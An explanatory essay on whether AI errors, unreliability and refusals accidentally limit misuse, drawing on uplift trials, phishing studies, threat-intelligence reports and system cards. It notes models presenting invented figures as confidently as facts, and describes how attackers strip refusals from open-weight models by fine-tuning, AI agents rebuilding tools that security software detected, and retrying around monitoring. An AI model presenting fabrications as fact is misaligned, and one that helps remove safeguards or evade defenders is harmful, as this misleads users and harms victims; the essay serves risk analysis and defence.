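# Unreliability, incompetence and refusal as accidental barriers to AI misuse

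## The claim that AI's faults limit its misuse

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, the AI company's programming tool, to attack about thirty organisations in September 2025. The tool's results included stolen passwords that did not work, and the attackers had to check everything before relying on it.

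AI systems make mistakes, invent facts, lose track of long tasks and decline requests, and people who use them to do harm run into these faults like everyone else. Some researchers infer that the faults partly protect the public, and that this protection will shrink as the systems improve.

1. Some people want to use AI to cause serious harm.
2. Faults in the AI make some of their attempts fail.
3. Other obstacles would not have stopped those attempts.
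4. Better AI removes the faults.
5. So, unless something replaces them, successful misuse rises.

An early version of this claim appears in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. The researchers monitored forums where people discuss disinformation, malware and fraud, and found plenty of talk about misusing GPT-3's predecessor but few experiments and no successful deployments. They judged that the threat from people of low or middling skill was not immediate, but added that "significant improvements in reliability could change this". They gave the example of a disinformation bot that writes coherent posts 99% of the time. The bot saves labour, but someone still has to read its output to catch the other 1%, which limits how far the operation can grow.

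The fault in that example makes the operation more expensive and keeps it small, but no attempt fails outright. The argument therefore has to count attempts that stay small, or that nobody bothers to make, as failures. The same researchers expected that more consistent and steerable models would attract more interest from malicious actors. If they were right, the faults also deter some people from trying, and that part of the protection is hard to observe because attacks that nobody attempts leave few traces.

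An AI's error rate alone is a poor guide to how much protection its errors give, because other obstacles may have stopped many of the same attacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hundred people attempt an attack with an AI's help and that errors in its advice spoil sixty of the attempts. If fifty-five of those sixty would have failed anyway, because the attackers could not get the materials or botched the execution, then perfect advice would produce only five more successful attacks.

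Better AI also helps defenders. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) links the risk to the balance between offence and defence, with risk rising where AI helps the attacker substantially more than the defender. The condition "unless something replaces them" therefore has to cover better defences as well as new restrictions on the AI.

### Terms

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause serious harm. Using a chatbot to write letters that swindle pensioners out of their savings is misuse, but falling ill after following its bad advice about wild mushrooms is not. Google DeepMind's definition adds that the use must go against the developer's intent. That would leave out a government or company that builds a model for attacks and so has no reason to train it to decline. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, a system can follow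 its instructions faithfully throughout a case of misuse, since the user supplies the harmful aim. A fault can therefore protect people by keeping the system from achieving that aim.

Uplift is how much more a person achieves with an AI system than with the other resources open to them, such as the internet. If a beginner bakes a decent loaf with a chatbot's help and a nearly decent one from a cookbook, the uplift is the difference between the loaves. Researchers measure it in uplift studies, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define as comparisons between people with access to an AI system and a baseline such as internet access alone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* puts the idea schematically:

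$$C_{\text{user,eff}} = f(C_{\text{user}}, C_{\text{AI}}, X)$$

Here $C_{\text{user}}$ is what the person can do unaided, $C_{\text{AI}}$ is what the AI can do, and $X$ is the outside access available for the assisted work. The formula is not based on numerical data, and it allows for AI help to be counterproductive, since confident but wrong advice can leave a person worse off than using a library would have.

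Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds at what it is able to do, which is different from the best it can do once. A fast car is still unreliable if it starts only four mornings in five.

An accidental barrier is an obstacle to misuse that nobody built for that purpose, such as a model's errors or an attacker's clumsiness. It resembles a window stuck shut with old paint, which may keep a burglar out as a lock would. Nobody checks whether the paint still holds, and a decorator may free the window without thinking about burglars. Deliberate barriers are built to prevent misuse. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists training interventions, software that screens content, and the enforcement of acceptable-use rules, all of which are deliberate barriers.

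Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to write down, such as how to ride a bicycle. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) write in *Misalignment or misuse?* that current language models may not put biological weapons within wide reach, partly because making such weapons requires laboratory know-how and equipment. A lack of tacit knowledge is an accidental barrier outside the AI, and a correct written answer may not remove it.

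An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers set during training, anyone can download, run privately and alter. The provider of a closed model, by contrast, can see who uses it and can withdraw access. Once the weights are released, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), developers can no longer trace what people do with the model, and malicious users can remove its safety features. The expertise needed to run the largest open-weight models and to fine-tune them (train them further on new data) is another accidental barrier, and it is why the framework attributes the risk from these models mainly to well-resourced actors.

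### Inability, inconsistency and refusal

A would-be attacker may fail to get help from a model for several reasons. The model may be unable to do the task, in which case asking again won't help until somebody builds a better model or gives it better tools. It may be able to do the task but succeed only occasionally. Repeated tries may then work, provided the user can tell a good answer from a bad one. Or the model may be able to do the task but refuse, and the user can reword the request, try another model or, with open weights, train the refusal away.

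Average scores blur the line between inability and inconsistency. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, separate them by running an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by taking actions itself) several times on each task. If $p_t$ is the share of runs in which the agent completes task $t$, its consistency over $T$ tasks works out as

$$C = 1 - \frac{4}{T}\sum_t p_t(1 - p_t)$$

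Two hypothetical agents each succeed in half of their runs. One always completes half of the tasks and never completes the rest, so every $p_t$ is 1 or 0, every term in the sum is 0, and the agent scores 1. The other succeeds at each task half the time, so every $p_t$ is 0.5, every term is 0.25, and the agent scores 0. An attacker would soon learn which tasks the consistent agent can complete, and would have to do the rest by hand. With the inconsistent agent, the attacker would have to check every result but could eventually get any single task done by retrying.

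Rabanser and colleagues also measure calibration, or whether an agent's stated confidence matches its rate of success. Bengio and colleagues use the word "hallucination" for cases where a model presents inaccurate or misleading information as fact, as with the passwords that did not work. An attacker can't tell which of these results are wrong without checking them. A tool that made just as many errors but marked its doubtful results would save the attacker most of that checking. Better calibration can therefore lower the barrier to misuse even when accuracy doesn't improve.

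Inability and refusal can also look alike to a user, who gets nothing useful either way. For open-weight models, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for worst-case testing that covers harm after malicious fine-tuning. A model that becomes dangerous after this fine-tuning already had the ability to cause harm, while one that remains useless had very little dangerous ability for its refusals to block.

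The user's own incompetence is a further obstacle. Novices ask the wrong question, misread a correct answer, miss an error that an expert would catch, or carry out the plan badly. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the release of GPT-2, proposed comparing the misuse potential of models partly by how much time and expertise people need to produce text of a given quality with and without the model. Incompetence also makes the AI's errors more damaging, because errors do the most harm when nobody notices them. A more accurate model therefore helps novices both by making fewer errors and by reducing the skill they need to find them, though it may not fully make up for their lack of practical skill.

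### Why refusal belongs with the accidental barriers

Refusal is a deliberate barrier, but how much it protects depends on circumstances the developer does not control, above all the quality of rival models. A refusal stops an attacker when no other model can help with the attack, but it may delay the attacker by only an afternoon when an open-weight model of similar quality is free to download. The protection can therefore weaken when another company releases a model, even if the refusing model has not changed.

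*The 2026 Singapore Consensus* says that open-weight models lag the best proprietary ones by only several months, and that users can trivially disable external safeguards such as content filters. At that pace, a proprietary model's refusal to use a new ability protects for only months against people who can run a large model themselves. The protection may last longer against people who cannot, so this deliberate barrier depends partly on an accidental one, their inability to run such a model.

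Refusal can also arise without being designed. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, gave language models a long prompt of fourteen fictional conversations with a helpful assistant. None of the conversations showed the assistant declining a dangerous request, yet the models often avoided harmful behaviour.

### Two senses of "aligned"

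Alignment research tries to make AI systems act on human intentions. Bengio and colleagues note in their definition that these may be the intentions of users, developers, particular communities or society as a whole. The choice matters a great deal for misuse, because "aligned" can mean that a model does what its user asks or that it also declines harmful requests.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used people's demonstrations and ratings to train versions of GPT-3, called InstructGPT, to follow users' inferred intentions. The paper acknowledges that a model that does this better is also easier to misuse. When a prompt told the models to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size. GPT-3's weaker ability to follow instructions had been a small accidental barrier to misuse,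 and the training removed it. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026), which presents a way of adapting practice prompts to the model in training, likewise concedes that a procedure for strengthening compliance with arbitrary instructions can strengthen compliance with harmful ones equally well.

Askell and colleagues, at Anthropic, used the broader sense. They called an AI aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless", and a harmless assistant politely refuses to help build a bomb. They expected helpfulness and harmlessness to conflict, and a few months later Bai, Jones and colleagues at the same company measured the conflict in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They collected two sets of conversations. In one, paid workers asked for help with ordinary text tasks and picked the more helpful of two replies. In the other, the workers tried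 to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one. The researchers then trained preference models, which learn to score replies as people would. A preference model trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance on the other. Assistants trained only to be helpful were far easier to push into harmful answers, while those trained for both qualities were very helpful and much less harmful.

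Making a model better at following instructions removes an accidental barrier to misuse, while making it better at declining harmful ones adds a deliberate barrier. A developer can do both in the same model, but the refusals are less likely to last. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that a tiny amount of further fine-tuning can overwrite the behaviour that this kind of training instils. A malicious owner of an open-weight model has reason to overwrite the refusals but not the helpfulness.

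Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung take the argument further. They grant that harmlessness training reduces the risk of misuse, but say that a system with too little training in helpfulness or honesty is arguably much less dangerous to begin with, even if nobody has taught it to refuse. Without any alignment, they argue, catastrophic misuse seems extremely hard, because alignment techniques make an AI's behaviour predictable and useful. They are discussing hypothetical AI that surpasses people at virtually all intellectual work, and they call the matter speculative; for current systems they suggest only that the same tradeoff might exist in a milder form. As they note, customers pay for usefulness, so few companies would want to sell an unaligned system. Developers will therefore train AI to follow instructions in any case, and the open questions are how much they also train it to refuse and how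 long that training holds.

### Which evidence bears on which premise

Threat-intelligence reports, in which companies describe the misuse they have caught, provide some evidence about whether people want to use AI for serious harm and whether its faults hinder them. The reports cover only detected attackers and usually only one company's models. Anthropic acknowledges the second limitation in its own report.

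Studies of attack plans on paper and trials in laboratories compare people with and without an AI's help. They bear on the premise that an AI's faults make attempts fail. If a study finds no uplift, the AI's advice may have been wrong, or the participants may have lacked the skill to carry out correct advice. The first explanation supports the claim that AI's faults limit its misuse, but the second describes an obstacle that might remain even if AI improved. A study can distinguish between them only if it records where the participants went wrong.

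The history of terrorists and criminals who failed without any AI is relevant to the premise about other obstacles. The more people who try to misuse AI would fail through their own incompetence anyway, the less protection can be credited to the AI's errors.

Repeated runs of the same task, and measurements of how long a task a model can complete, are evidence about whether better AI removes the faults and how quickly. They also matter to the dispute over whether the lost protection should count against research that makes AI more reliable. Tests of how easily users get around refusals, and comparisons between open-weight and closed models, are evidence about the conclusion's condition that nothing replaces the faults as they disappear.

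## Which kinds of misuse survive mistakes

An error rate that ruins one crime may hardly affect another. A thief who walks down a street trying car doors loses a few seconds on each locked one, knows at once that it is locked, and can move on to the next. Someone who packs a parachute badly learns of the mistake too late to do anything about it. How far an AI's errors protect the public therefore depends on what a failure does to the attacker, which comes down to four questions:

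1. What does a failed attempt cost?
2. Can the attacker see that it has failed?
3. Can the attacker repair the fault or try again?
4. Does the failure expose the attacker?

Error-tolerant misuse succeeds even when many attempts or steps fail, because the failures are minor, visible or repairable. One undetected mistake can ruin error-intolerant misuse, where failures are serious, hidden or final. Most crimes fall between these extremes, and a crime can be error-tolerant by some of the four answers but not by others. The car thief loses almost nothing when an attempt fails, but every door he tries gives a neighbour another chance to notice him.

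### How errors add up

Take a plan of $n$ steps, all of which have to go right. If an AI gets each step right with probability $p$ and nobody corrects its errors, the whole plan succeeds with probability

$$P = p^n$$

A 20-step plan succeeds 12% of the time when each step has a success probability of $p = 0.90$, 36% at 0.95 and 82% at 0.99. Cutting the error rate per step from 10% to 1% makes this plan almost seven times as likely to work, but only raises a single-step task's success rate from 90% to 99%. An AI's errors protect most against misuse that depends on long plans nobody can check, though this protection also shrinks fastest as the AI improves.

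Now suppose that the attacker checks each step and manages to catch and repair a share $c$ of the errors. Each step then comes out right with probability

$$p' = p + (1 - p)c$$

If the AI gets each step right with probability $p = 0.90$ and the user catches and fixes a fraction $c = 0.8$ of its errors, the chance of success is 98% per step and 67% over 20 steps. With the same AI, that makes the plan more than five times as likely to work as it would be if the user caught no errors. A novice who catches only a fifth of the errors has a 92% chance per step and 19% overall.

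Many attackers don't need any particular attempt to work, because they can keep trying. Let $s$ be the chance that one attempt succeeds and $d$ the chance that a failure ends the campaign, for instance because the police arrive or the only set of equipment is ruined. A failure that doesn't end the campaign leaves the attacker where they started, so the chance $E$ of succeeding eventually satisfies $E = s + (1-s)(1-d)E$, which gives

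$$E = \frac{s}{s + (1 - s)d}$$

At $s = 0.01$, an attacker who is never stopped by failure ($d = 0$) is certain to succeed eventually. The chance of ever succeeding drops to about 50% if one failure in a hundred ends the campaign, and to about 5% if one in five does. If better AI raises $s$ to 0.1, the attacker who is never stopped by failure succeeds sooner, after about 10 attempts on average instead of 100. If one failure in five ends the campaign, the same improvement raises the chance of ever succeeding from about 5% to 36%.

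All three formulas assume independence, meaning that one failure doesn't change the probability of the next. This assumption is most likely to be wrong for retries, because an AI that consistently fails at a particular task will keep failing when it tries again, whatever its average success rate across tasks.

Errors within a plan can also cluster. If all 20 steps depend on one judgement that the AI gets right 90% of the time, and nothing else goes wrong, the plan succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 12% if each step independently had a 90% chance of success. Clustering also makes self-checking less useful to the attacker, because an AI that reviews its own work may miss the errors that came from a false belief it still holds. Failures may also change later attempts, since an attacker who learns from them raises $s$ and a defender who learns from them raises $d$.

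The table places five kinds of misuse on the scale, for an individual or small group of modest means. The placements are rough.

| Misuse | Cost of a failure | Visible? | Repairable? | Exposes the attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk fraud and phishing | Cents for a message, more for a long exchange | Yes | Yes, by trying someone else | Seldom |
| Influence campaigns | Little | Low readership is visible, its cause often isn't | Yes | Sometimes, along with the whole network |
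| Network intrusion | Little until defenders notice | Usually | Usually, until defenders notice | Often enough to matter |
| Software for conventional weapons | Little in simulation, hardware and time in the field | Yes in simulation, less clearly in the field | Quickly in simulation, slowly in the field | Mainly in the field |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Materials, time and perhaps the attacker's health | Often only late | Slowly, if at all | Through purchases and accidents |

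### Fraud and phishing

*Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) explains what limits a fraud when its errors do the scammer little harm. The emails it studies promise a share of a West African fortune. By the time it was written, the scam was so well known that Google suggested "Nigerian Scam" to people who typed "Nigeria". Scammers could easily have named another country, yet 51% of the emails in one online catalogue still named Nigeria.

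Herley's explanation starts from the scammer's costs. Sending the email is almost free, but each person who replies takes up a good deal of the scammer's time, and many of them back out before paying. Herley calls these people false positives. Suppose that a share $v$ of the population would pay in the end, that each payer brings a net gain $G$, and that each pursuit of someone who doesn't pay costs $C$. Pursuing everybody is profitable only if

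$$v > \frac{C}{G + C}$$

If 1% of people would pay, a scammer who pursues everyone profits only if the gain from each payer exceeds 99 times the cost of a wasted pursuit. Herley guesses that one person in 10,000 or fewer would fall for the Nigerian story, so the scammer has to be selective. Sensible people delete the absurd email, and those who reply are unusually likely to pay. A more believable email would attract more replies, including more from people who would pay, but it would make less money because the scammer would pursue more people who wouldn't.

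As payers become scarcer, the number of victims worth pursuing falls faster than the share of payers. In one of Herley's worked cases, the gain is nine times the cost, and the scammer can tell a future payer from someone else 90% of the time when shown one of each. When the share of payers falls from one in ten to one in a hundred, the number of victims worth pursuing falls almost 24-fold.

A false or clumsy sentence in the opening email would therefore do this scammer little harm, and an AI that wrote it perfectly might only bring him more replies from people who won't pay. AI could help him far more by taking over the correspondence. To use invented figures, if each payer brings in $2,000 and each wasted exchange costs $20 of the scammer's time, pursuing everyone is worthwhile only if at least about one person in 100 would pay. If a chatbot cuts the cost to 20 cents, one in 10,000 is enough.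 Even if the chatbot bungled half of its conversations with people who would otherwise pay, one in 5,000 would be enough.

Some stages of fraud tolerate mistakes better than others. Herley assumes the risk of arrest is negligible, which amounts to setting $d$ close to zero, but he points out that emptying a bank account requires recruiting people to move the money. A stolen password is worthless to a thief who can't get the money out. He also suggests planting plausible targets who will never pay, to exploit the scammer's weakness.

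Researchers have since measured how well AI carries out the opening stage of a related crime. Phishing emails trick people into clicking a link or giving up a password, and spear phishing tailors the email to its recipient. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested both on 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. Language models running on the researchers' own hardware summarised web search results about each person and used the summary to write a tailored email. Of those who received these emails, 10.0% clicked the link, compared with 3.7% for a generic email written by AI, 4.1% for a generic email written by a human, and 24.2% for emails that a security researcher had tailored by hand.

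The AI made many mistakes. Some profiles mixed up people with similar names, and the researchers threw out four emails as inappropriate, probably because the model had invented things. More information didn't help. Staff with the most material about them online clicked about half as often as the others, and the researchers found that the model tended to drift from the facts when it had many to work with.

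None of this made the AI's emails much less economical. They cost less than three cents each, or about 30 cents a click. The human expert took seven minutes per email and would get about two clicks per hour of work. The AI took 45 seconds per email on a single graphics processor, so it would get about eight clicks an hour while running unattended. Although it was less than half as persuasive as the expert, it would still be the better value for an attacker who wants many victims and doesn't care who they are.

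Most of the generic emails went to staff about whom the search had found nothing, so the comparison with them needs some care. Among 600 staff who had an online presence and got a generic email as a control, click rates ranged from 3.3% to 7.6% depending on the group, so the headline figures probably overstate how much tailoring helped. The university had warned everyone that a test was coming, which would have lowered the click rates, and had set its spam filter to let the emails through, which would have raised the number that arrived. When the researchers tested the filter separately on their emails, it flagged one in 3,949. An attacker would also have to do more after the click to steal anything.

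Czybik and colleagues also found a case where failures are not independent. Their emails reused a limited set of invented senders, so a defender who spotted the pattern could have blocked the whole campaign by filtering out those names. An attacker who sends thousands of emails can still succeed if most of them fail independently, but a shared flaw may stop them all.

In a smaller experiment, the AI did better still. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, divided 101 people into four groups. Ordinary scam emails got 12% of recipients to click, while emails from human experts and fully automated AI emails each got 54%, even though 12% of the profiles used to write the AI emails were inaccurate. With human help, the AI's rate was 56%, but a difference that small isn't meaningful in groups of about 25. Since correcting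 the AI's work added so little, its errors can't have held the attack back much. The participants had signed up for what they were told were targeted marketing emails and had disclosed their employer and field, which may explain why they clicked so much more often than the university's staff. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation makes large phishing campaigns up to 50 times more profitable.

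### Influence campaigns

Attempts to sway public opinion through fake accounts and websites also survive many errors, since most readers never check a false claim and a failed post does the campaign little harm. These campaigns usually lack readers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French advertising agency that used Claude to fill about seventy fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some twenty languages. Most got little response from real people, and more accurate articles would hardly have changed that, though Anthropic shut the operation's account down before it had time to build an audience.

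The mistakes that damage a campaign are those that reveal who is behind it. Investigators tied the seventy sites to a single operator because the sites shared hosting. The garbled 1% of posts in the GPT-3 researchers' example may matter for a similar reason, because one nonsensical post can lead people to suspect an account, and then every other account that behaves like it.

### Intrusions: cheap failures until someone notices

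Breaking into a computer network looks like a clear case of misuse that can succeed despite errors. According to *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025), attackers need only one successful exploit while defenders have to guard against every possible one, so an AI that makes errors is harder to use in defence than in attack. Most failures are also easy to see. Attackers can check a stolen password by trying to log in, which is why the false passwords in the 2025 espionage campaign delayed them but didn't stop the operation.

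*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) agrees that unreliable tools probably hamper attackers less than defenders, but adds that failed attacks can reveal an attacker's intentions, equipment and abilities. More attacks also give defenders more chances to find an attacker and trace other attacks to the same source. A single alarm can therefore end an intrusion that could tolerate errors at nearly every step.

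The chance that an intrusion succeeds depends heavily on whether the AI can retry and how often its failures are discovered. If an intrusion takes 20 steps and the AI fails half of its attempts at each one, its chance of completing all 20 without retries is about one in a million. With unlimited retries and no risk of discovery, it succeeds every time. If one failure in fifty gives the intruder away, the AI eventually completes each step with a probability of 98%, and the whole intrusion succeeds 67% of the time. If one failure in ten gives the intruder away, the intrusion succeeds 15% of the time.

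An AI's errors therefore protect a well-monitored network much better than a neglected one, because each extra attempt gives watching defenders another chance to notice the intruder. More accurate AI weakens both this accidental barrier and the monitoring it depends on, because an intruder who fails less often is harder to detect. Detection doesn't always stop an intruder, either. Anthropic found a Russian espionage group whose AI agents automatically rebuilt any tool that security software had detected.

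Experiments are needed to determine how these effects balance out, as *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) argues in response to claims that AI inherently favours attackers. It proposes testing attack and defence side by side under the same constraints, timing both, and gradually adding the obstacles that slow real defenders, such as security updates that organisations install in stages.

### Weapons: simulation and the field

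Software for conventional weapons tolerates errors as long as it stays on a computer. A simulated rocket can crash a thousand times, and each crash uses a little computing time and leaves a full record of what happened. In the second formula, $c$ is high because a programmer can find and fix most of the faults.

A simulation only exposes the errors that it represents. If it models the air or the motor wrongly, the software may pass every simulated flight and fail the first real one, so $c$ is close to zero for such errors. A failed flight destroys equipment, may leave its cause in doubt and can attract attention. It ends the attempt for a group with only one rocket, but it can still be useful to a group with more. It apparently was useful to a weapons cell in Yemen that Anthropic caught asking Claude, within hours of a failed test, what had gone wrong.

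Among the five kinds of misuse, chemical and biological weapons are the least tolerant of mistakes. An early mistake may not show until the end, when it is hard to tell which step caused it. Replacing spoiled materials takes time and may mean going back to suppliers who ask questions, and some mistakes injure the person who makes them. For someone working alone without much training, $c$ is low and $d$ is high, so the AI's own accuracy might be expected to matter most here.

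Attackers also make mistakes when carrying out the AI's advice. Suppose that a project has 20 steps, that the AI's advice is right 90% of the time, and that the attacker carries out correct advice properly 90% of the time. Both go right in 81% of steps, so the whole project succeeds about 1.5% of the time. Raising the AI's accuracy to 99% increases the success rate to 10%, but raising it to 100% increases the rate only to 12%, because the attacker still lacks tacit knowledge. Whether better advice is dangerous on its own therefore depends on how often the attacker makes mistakes at the bench, and on whether the AI can also help prevent them.

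### Does error tolerance belong to the crime or to the attacker?

Whether misuse survives mistakes seems to depend largely on how much money the attacker has. Herley gives the example of a fraud that costs $20 per attempt and succeeds once in a thousand attempts, but is profitable on average. A scammer who starts with $10,000 has about a 60% chance of running out of money before finding a single victim. With $100,000, the chance is below 1%. One might conclude that "error-tolerant" describes wealthy attackers rather than kinds of crime.

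How well a crime tolerates mistakes depends on who attempts it as well as on the crime itself. Calling a crime error-tolerant without naming an attacker assumes someone of modest means. Anthropic describes scientists in well-equipped, state-linked laboratories using Claude in research on dangerous viruses, though it does not accuse them of intending harm. A mistake that would end a lone amateur's attempt is an ordinary failed experiment in such a laboratory, where the staff can run it again.

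The type of crime still matters, for two reasons. First, a wasted phishing email costs any attacker less than a wasted weapon, so crimes rank in much the same order for rich and poor attackers. Second, money buys more attempts but doesn't necessarily make failure less dangerous. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and one failure in five ends the campaign, the chance of eventual success never rises above about 5%, however many attempts the attacker can pay for. To get past that limit, the attacker has to improve the attempts or make failure less dangerous, for example by working from a country that won't arrest them. Governments can often do both, but few lone criminals can.

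Anthropic notes that when AI does the work of an intrusion, each campaign costs less while the possible gain stays about the same, so targets that were barely worth attacking become worthwhile. Cheaper AI can therefore make a crime profitable despite errors that would previously have made it unprofitable.

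## Flawed attack plans in studies done on paper

A biological attack leaves a small group less room for mistakes than most other kinds of misuse, so an AI's errors ought to protect the public most there. Researchers can't test this by letting volunteers build a weapon, so they ask people only to write an attack plan or answer hazardous biology questions. Some participants use an AI model and the internet, a control group uses the internet alone, and experts score both groups' written work.

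Graders can score a plan by awarding points for each part the participant gets right and by counting its critical failures, which are mistakes or omissions that would make the whole plan fail however good the rest is. A cake recipe that lists every ingredient in the right quantity but never mentions an oven would earn most of the points and have one critical failure. Because one critical failure is enough to make a plan fail, an AI can make plans much better without making any of them work.

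### The studies of 2024

The two best-known early studies are out of date because they tested models several generations behind today's. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, recruited 36 people, including experts, students and novices. Some had only the internet, and the others also had one of two chatbots. Scores were slightly lower with one chatbot and slightly higher with the other, but chance could easily explain both differences. Novices with a chatbot wrote plans with major flaws that made success extremely unlikely.

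RAND divided 36 people among three conditions, which left each group too small to reveal a modest effect. It also used publicly available models that refused some requests, so its result combines the effect of those refusals with the effect of gaps in the models' knowledge.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) was larger and reduced the second problem by giving its experts a research version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards. Fifty people with PhD-level training and fifty students worked on tasks in planning a biological threat. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 for experts and 0.25 for students, and completeness by 0.82 and 0.41. OpenAI reported no statistically significant effect overall, but all four scores rose, and experts gained more than students on both measures. OpenAI later tested GPT-4o with experts and novices,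 using rubrics written with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific, and judged that this model didn't advance the creation of biological threats enough to count as a medium risk.

### Better plans with fatal mistakes

Anthropic ran similar trials with novices in 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, describes one of them in *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of its comparison of seven AI developers. Groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, another also had a version of Claude without safeguards, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no human uplift trial for the other six developers. Much of the later evidence on planning also comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models.

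In March 2025, Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* reported that novices planned somewhat better with the company's model, but that even the highest-scoring plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice. Anthropic didn't treat such mistakes as a lasting protection. When it released Claude Opus 4 two months later, it could no longer confidently rule out that its best model would help someone with basic scientific training who tried to develop these weapons.

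Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, gives the fullest count of critical failures. Biologists with PhDs, but no background in weapons or defence, had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure already in the scientific literature. The 96-point rubric listed 18 critical failures, any of which would guarantee that the whole procedure failed.

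| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

Nobody produced a complete protocol. The best attempt with Mythos Preview and the best with Opus 4.6 each had two critical failures, and everyone else had at least four. Before the trial, Anthropic had said it would consider an average below 1.8 notable. Six other biologists, who had only the internet, averaged 11.6 critical failures according to *claude mythos preview*, an unofficial wiki page whose figure for Opus 4.6 differs slightly from Anthropic's. The Opus 4.6 group appeared to do worse than the Opus 4.5 group, but this may mean little because the groups were small and the Opus 4.5 group could spread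 its 16 hours over four days instead of three.

Secondary accounts of this trial put the average score at 0.64 of the maximum with Mythos Preview and 0.37 with the internet alone. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of part of the card, gives a range from 0.27 for a control group to 0.68 for the model working alone. The two low figures may differ because the trial's chart includes an older control group from the Opus 4.5 trial. By either set of figures, the model made the protocols much better, but none of them would have worked as written.

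In a separate trial, ten biologists with similar training had up to 16 hours to plan a biological catastrophe with Mythos Preview's help. The trial had no internet-only group, so outside experts judged how much the model had contributed. The experts found that no plan both benefited greatly from the model's help and was likely to succeed, and even the best plans had technical gaps.

About two months later, Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 reported a trial with stronger teams. Each of the five teams combined a biologist with a PhD, an expert in operations and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift in most parts of the work, but experts found critical gaps in every plan. In a parallel trial on chemical weapons, seven chemists who used the model did better than three who had only the internet. The model users' plans looked plausible on paper, but they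 depended on untested physical assumptions and ran into problems of scale that the model couldn't solve.

In September 2026, Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1 described an exercise in which the company's science fellows tried to design an agent capable of mass harm. The model contributed a great deal to the design, but reviewers rated the plans only marginally feasible because the laboratory protocols and practical arrangements had significant gaps.

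For biology, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) relies on automated tests, probing by experts and earlier laboratory studies, and lists no trial in which people write plans. One of the automated tests has 60 questions about practical know-how that is hard to find in print. Astra answered 63% correctly, but it refused many questions, and its score rises to 90% when OpenAI counts every refusal as a correct answer. The experts' consensus answers scored 80%, so whether Astra does better or worse than the experts on this test depends on how it would have answered the questions it refused.

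### The flaws and who can see them

The same kinds of mistake recur across Anthropic's system cards. The models invented citations and data, made arithmetical errors, forgot constraints during long sessions and chose elaborate designs over simple ones that were more likely to work. They also gave optimistic plans that they withdrew when challenged. Testers of Mythos Preview complained that it stated speculation as confidently as established fact, and one said that some of its technical suggestions "would actually guarantee failure".

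Of these mistakes, guessed quantities are much harder to find than arithmetic errors or missing citations. Anyone patient enough to redo a calculation can find an arithmetic error, and a reader who looks for a citation will notice that it is missing. According to the chemists who tested Mythos 5, the model presented figures in the same way whether it had looked them up, estimated them or made them up, and the only way to tell was to work them out independently. That takes much of the expertise that the user wanted the AI to supply.

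The mistakes that users introduce themselves are probably the hardest to spot. Graders of the ten-person trial found cases where a participant proposed an unworkable idea and Mythos Preview built on it without questioning the premise. This may be becoming less common, since the science fellows who used Mythos 5.1 said that it did push back on weak ideas. But the same card says that mistakes still tended to get past users who didn't know how to challenge the model.

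Experts who tested Mythos Preview repeatedly said that the model was most helpful in areas the user knew little about. One cautioned that people may just be worse at recognising errors outside their own field. If so, novices' own reports of how much an AI helped them are poor evidence of uplift, because novices would find a wrong answer as helpful as a right one if they didn't notice the error.

### When people do worse than their AI

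*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) was a larger comparison that used questions instead of complete plans. It tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments on eight sets of computer-based tasks, the most involved of which allowed up to 13 hours. People in the AI group could consult and cross-check several leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, late in the study, Claude Opus 4.

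According to the paper, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as the control group (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). But this figure is an odds ratio, meaning the odds of a right answer with AI divided by the odds without it. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 3.5 times the control group's accuracy. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks with an expert score, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and no AI.

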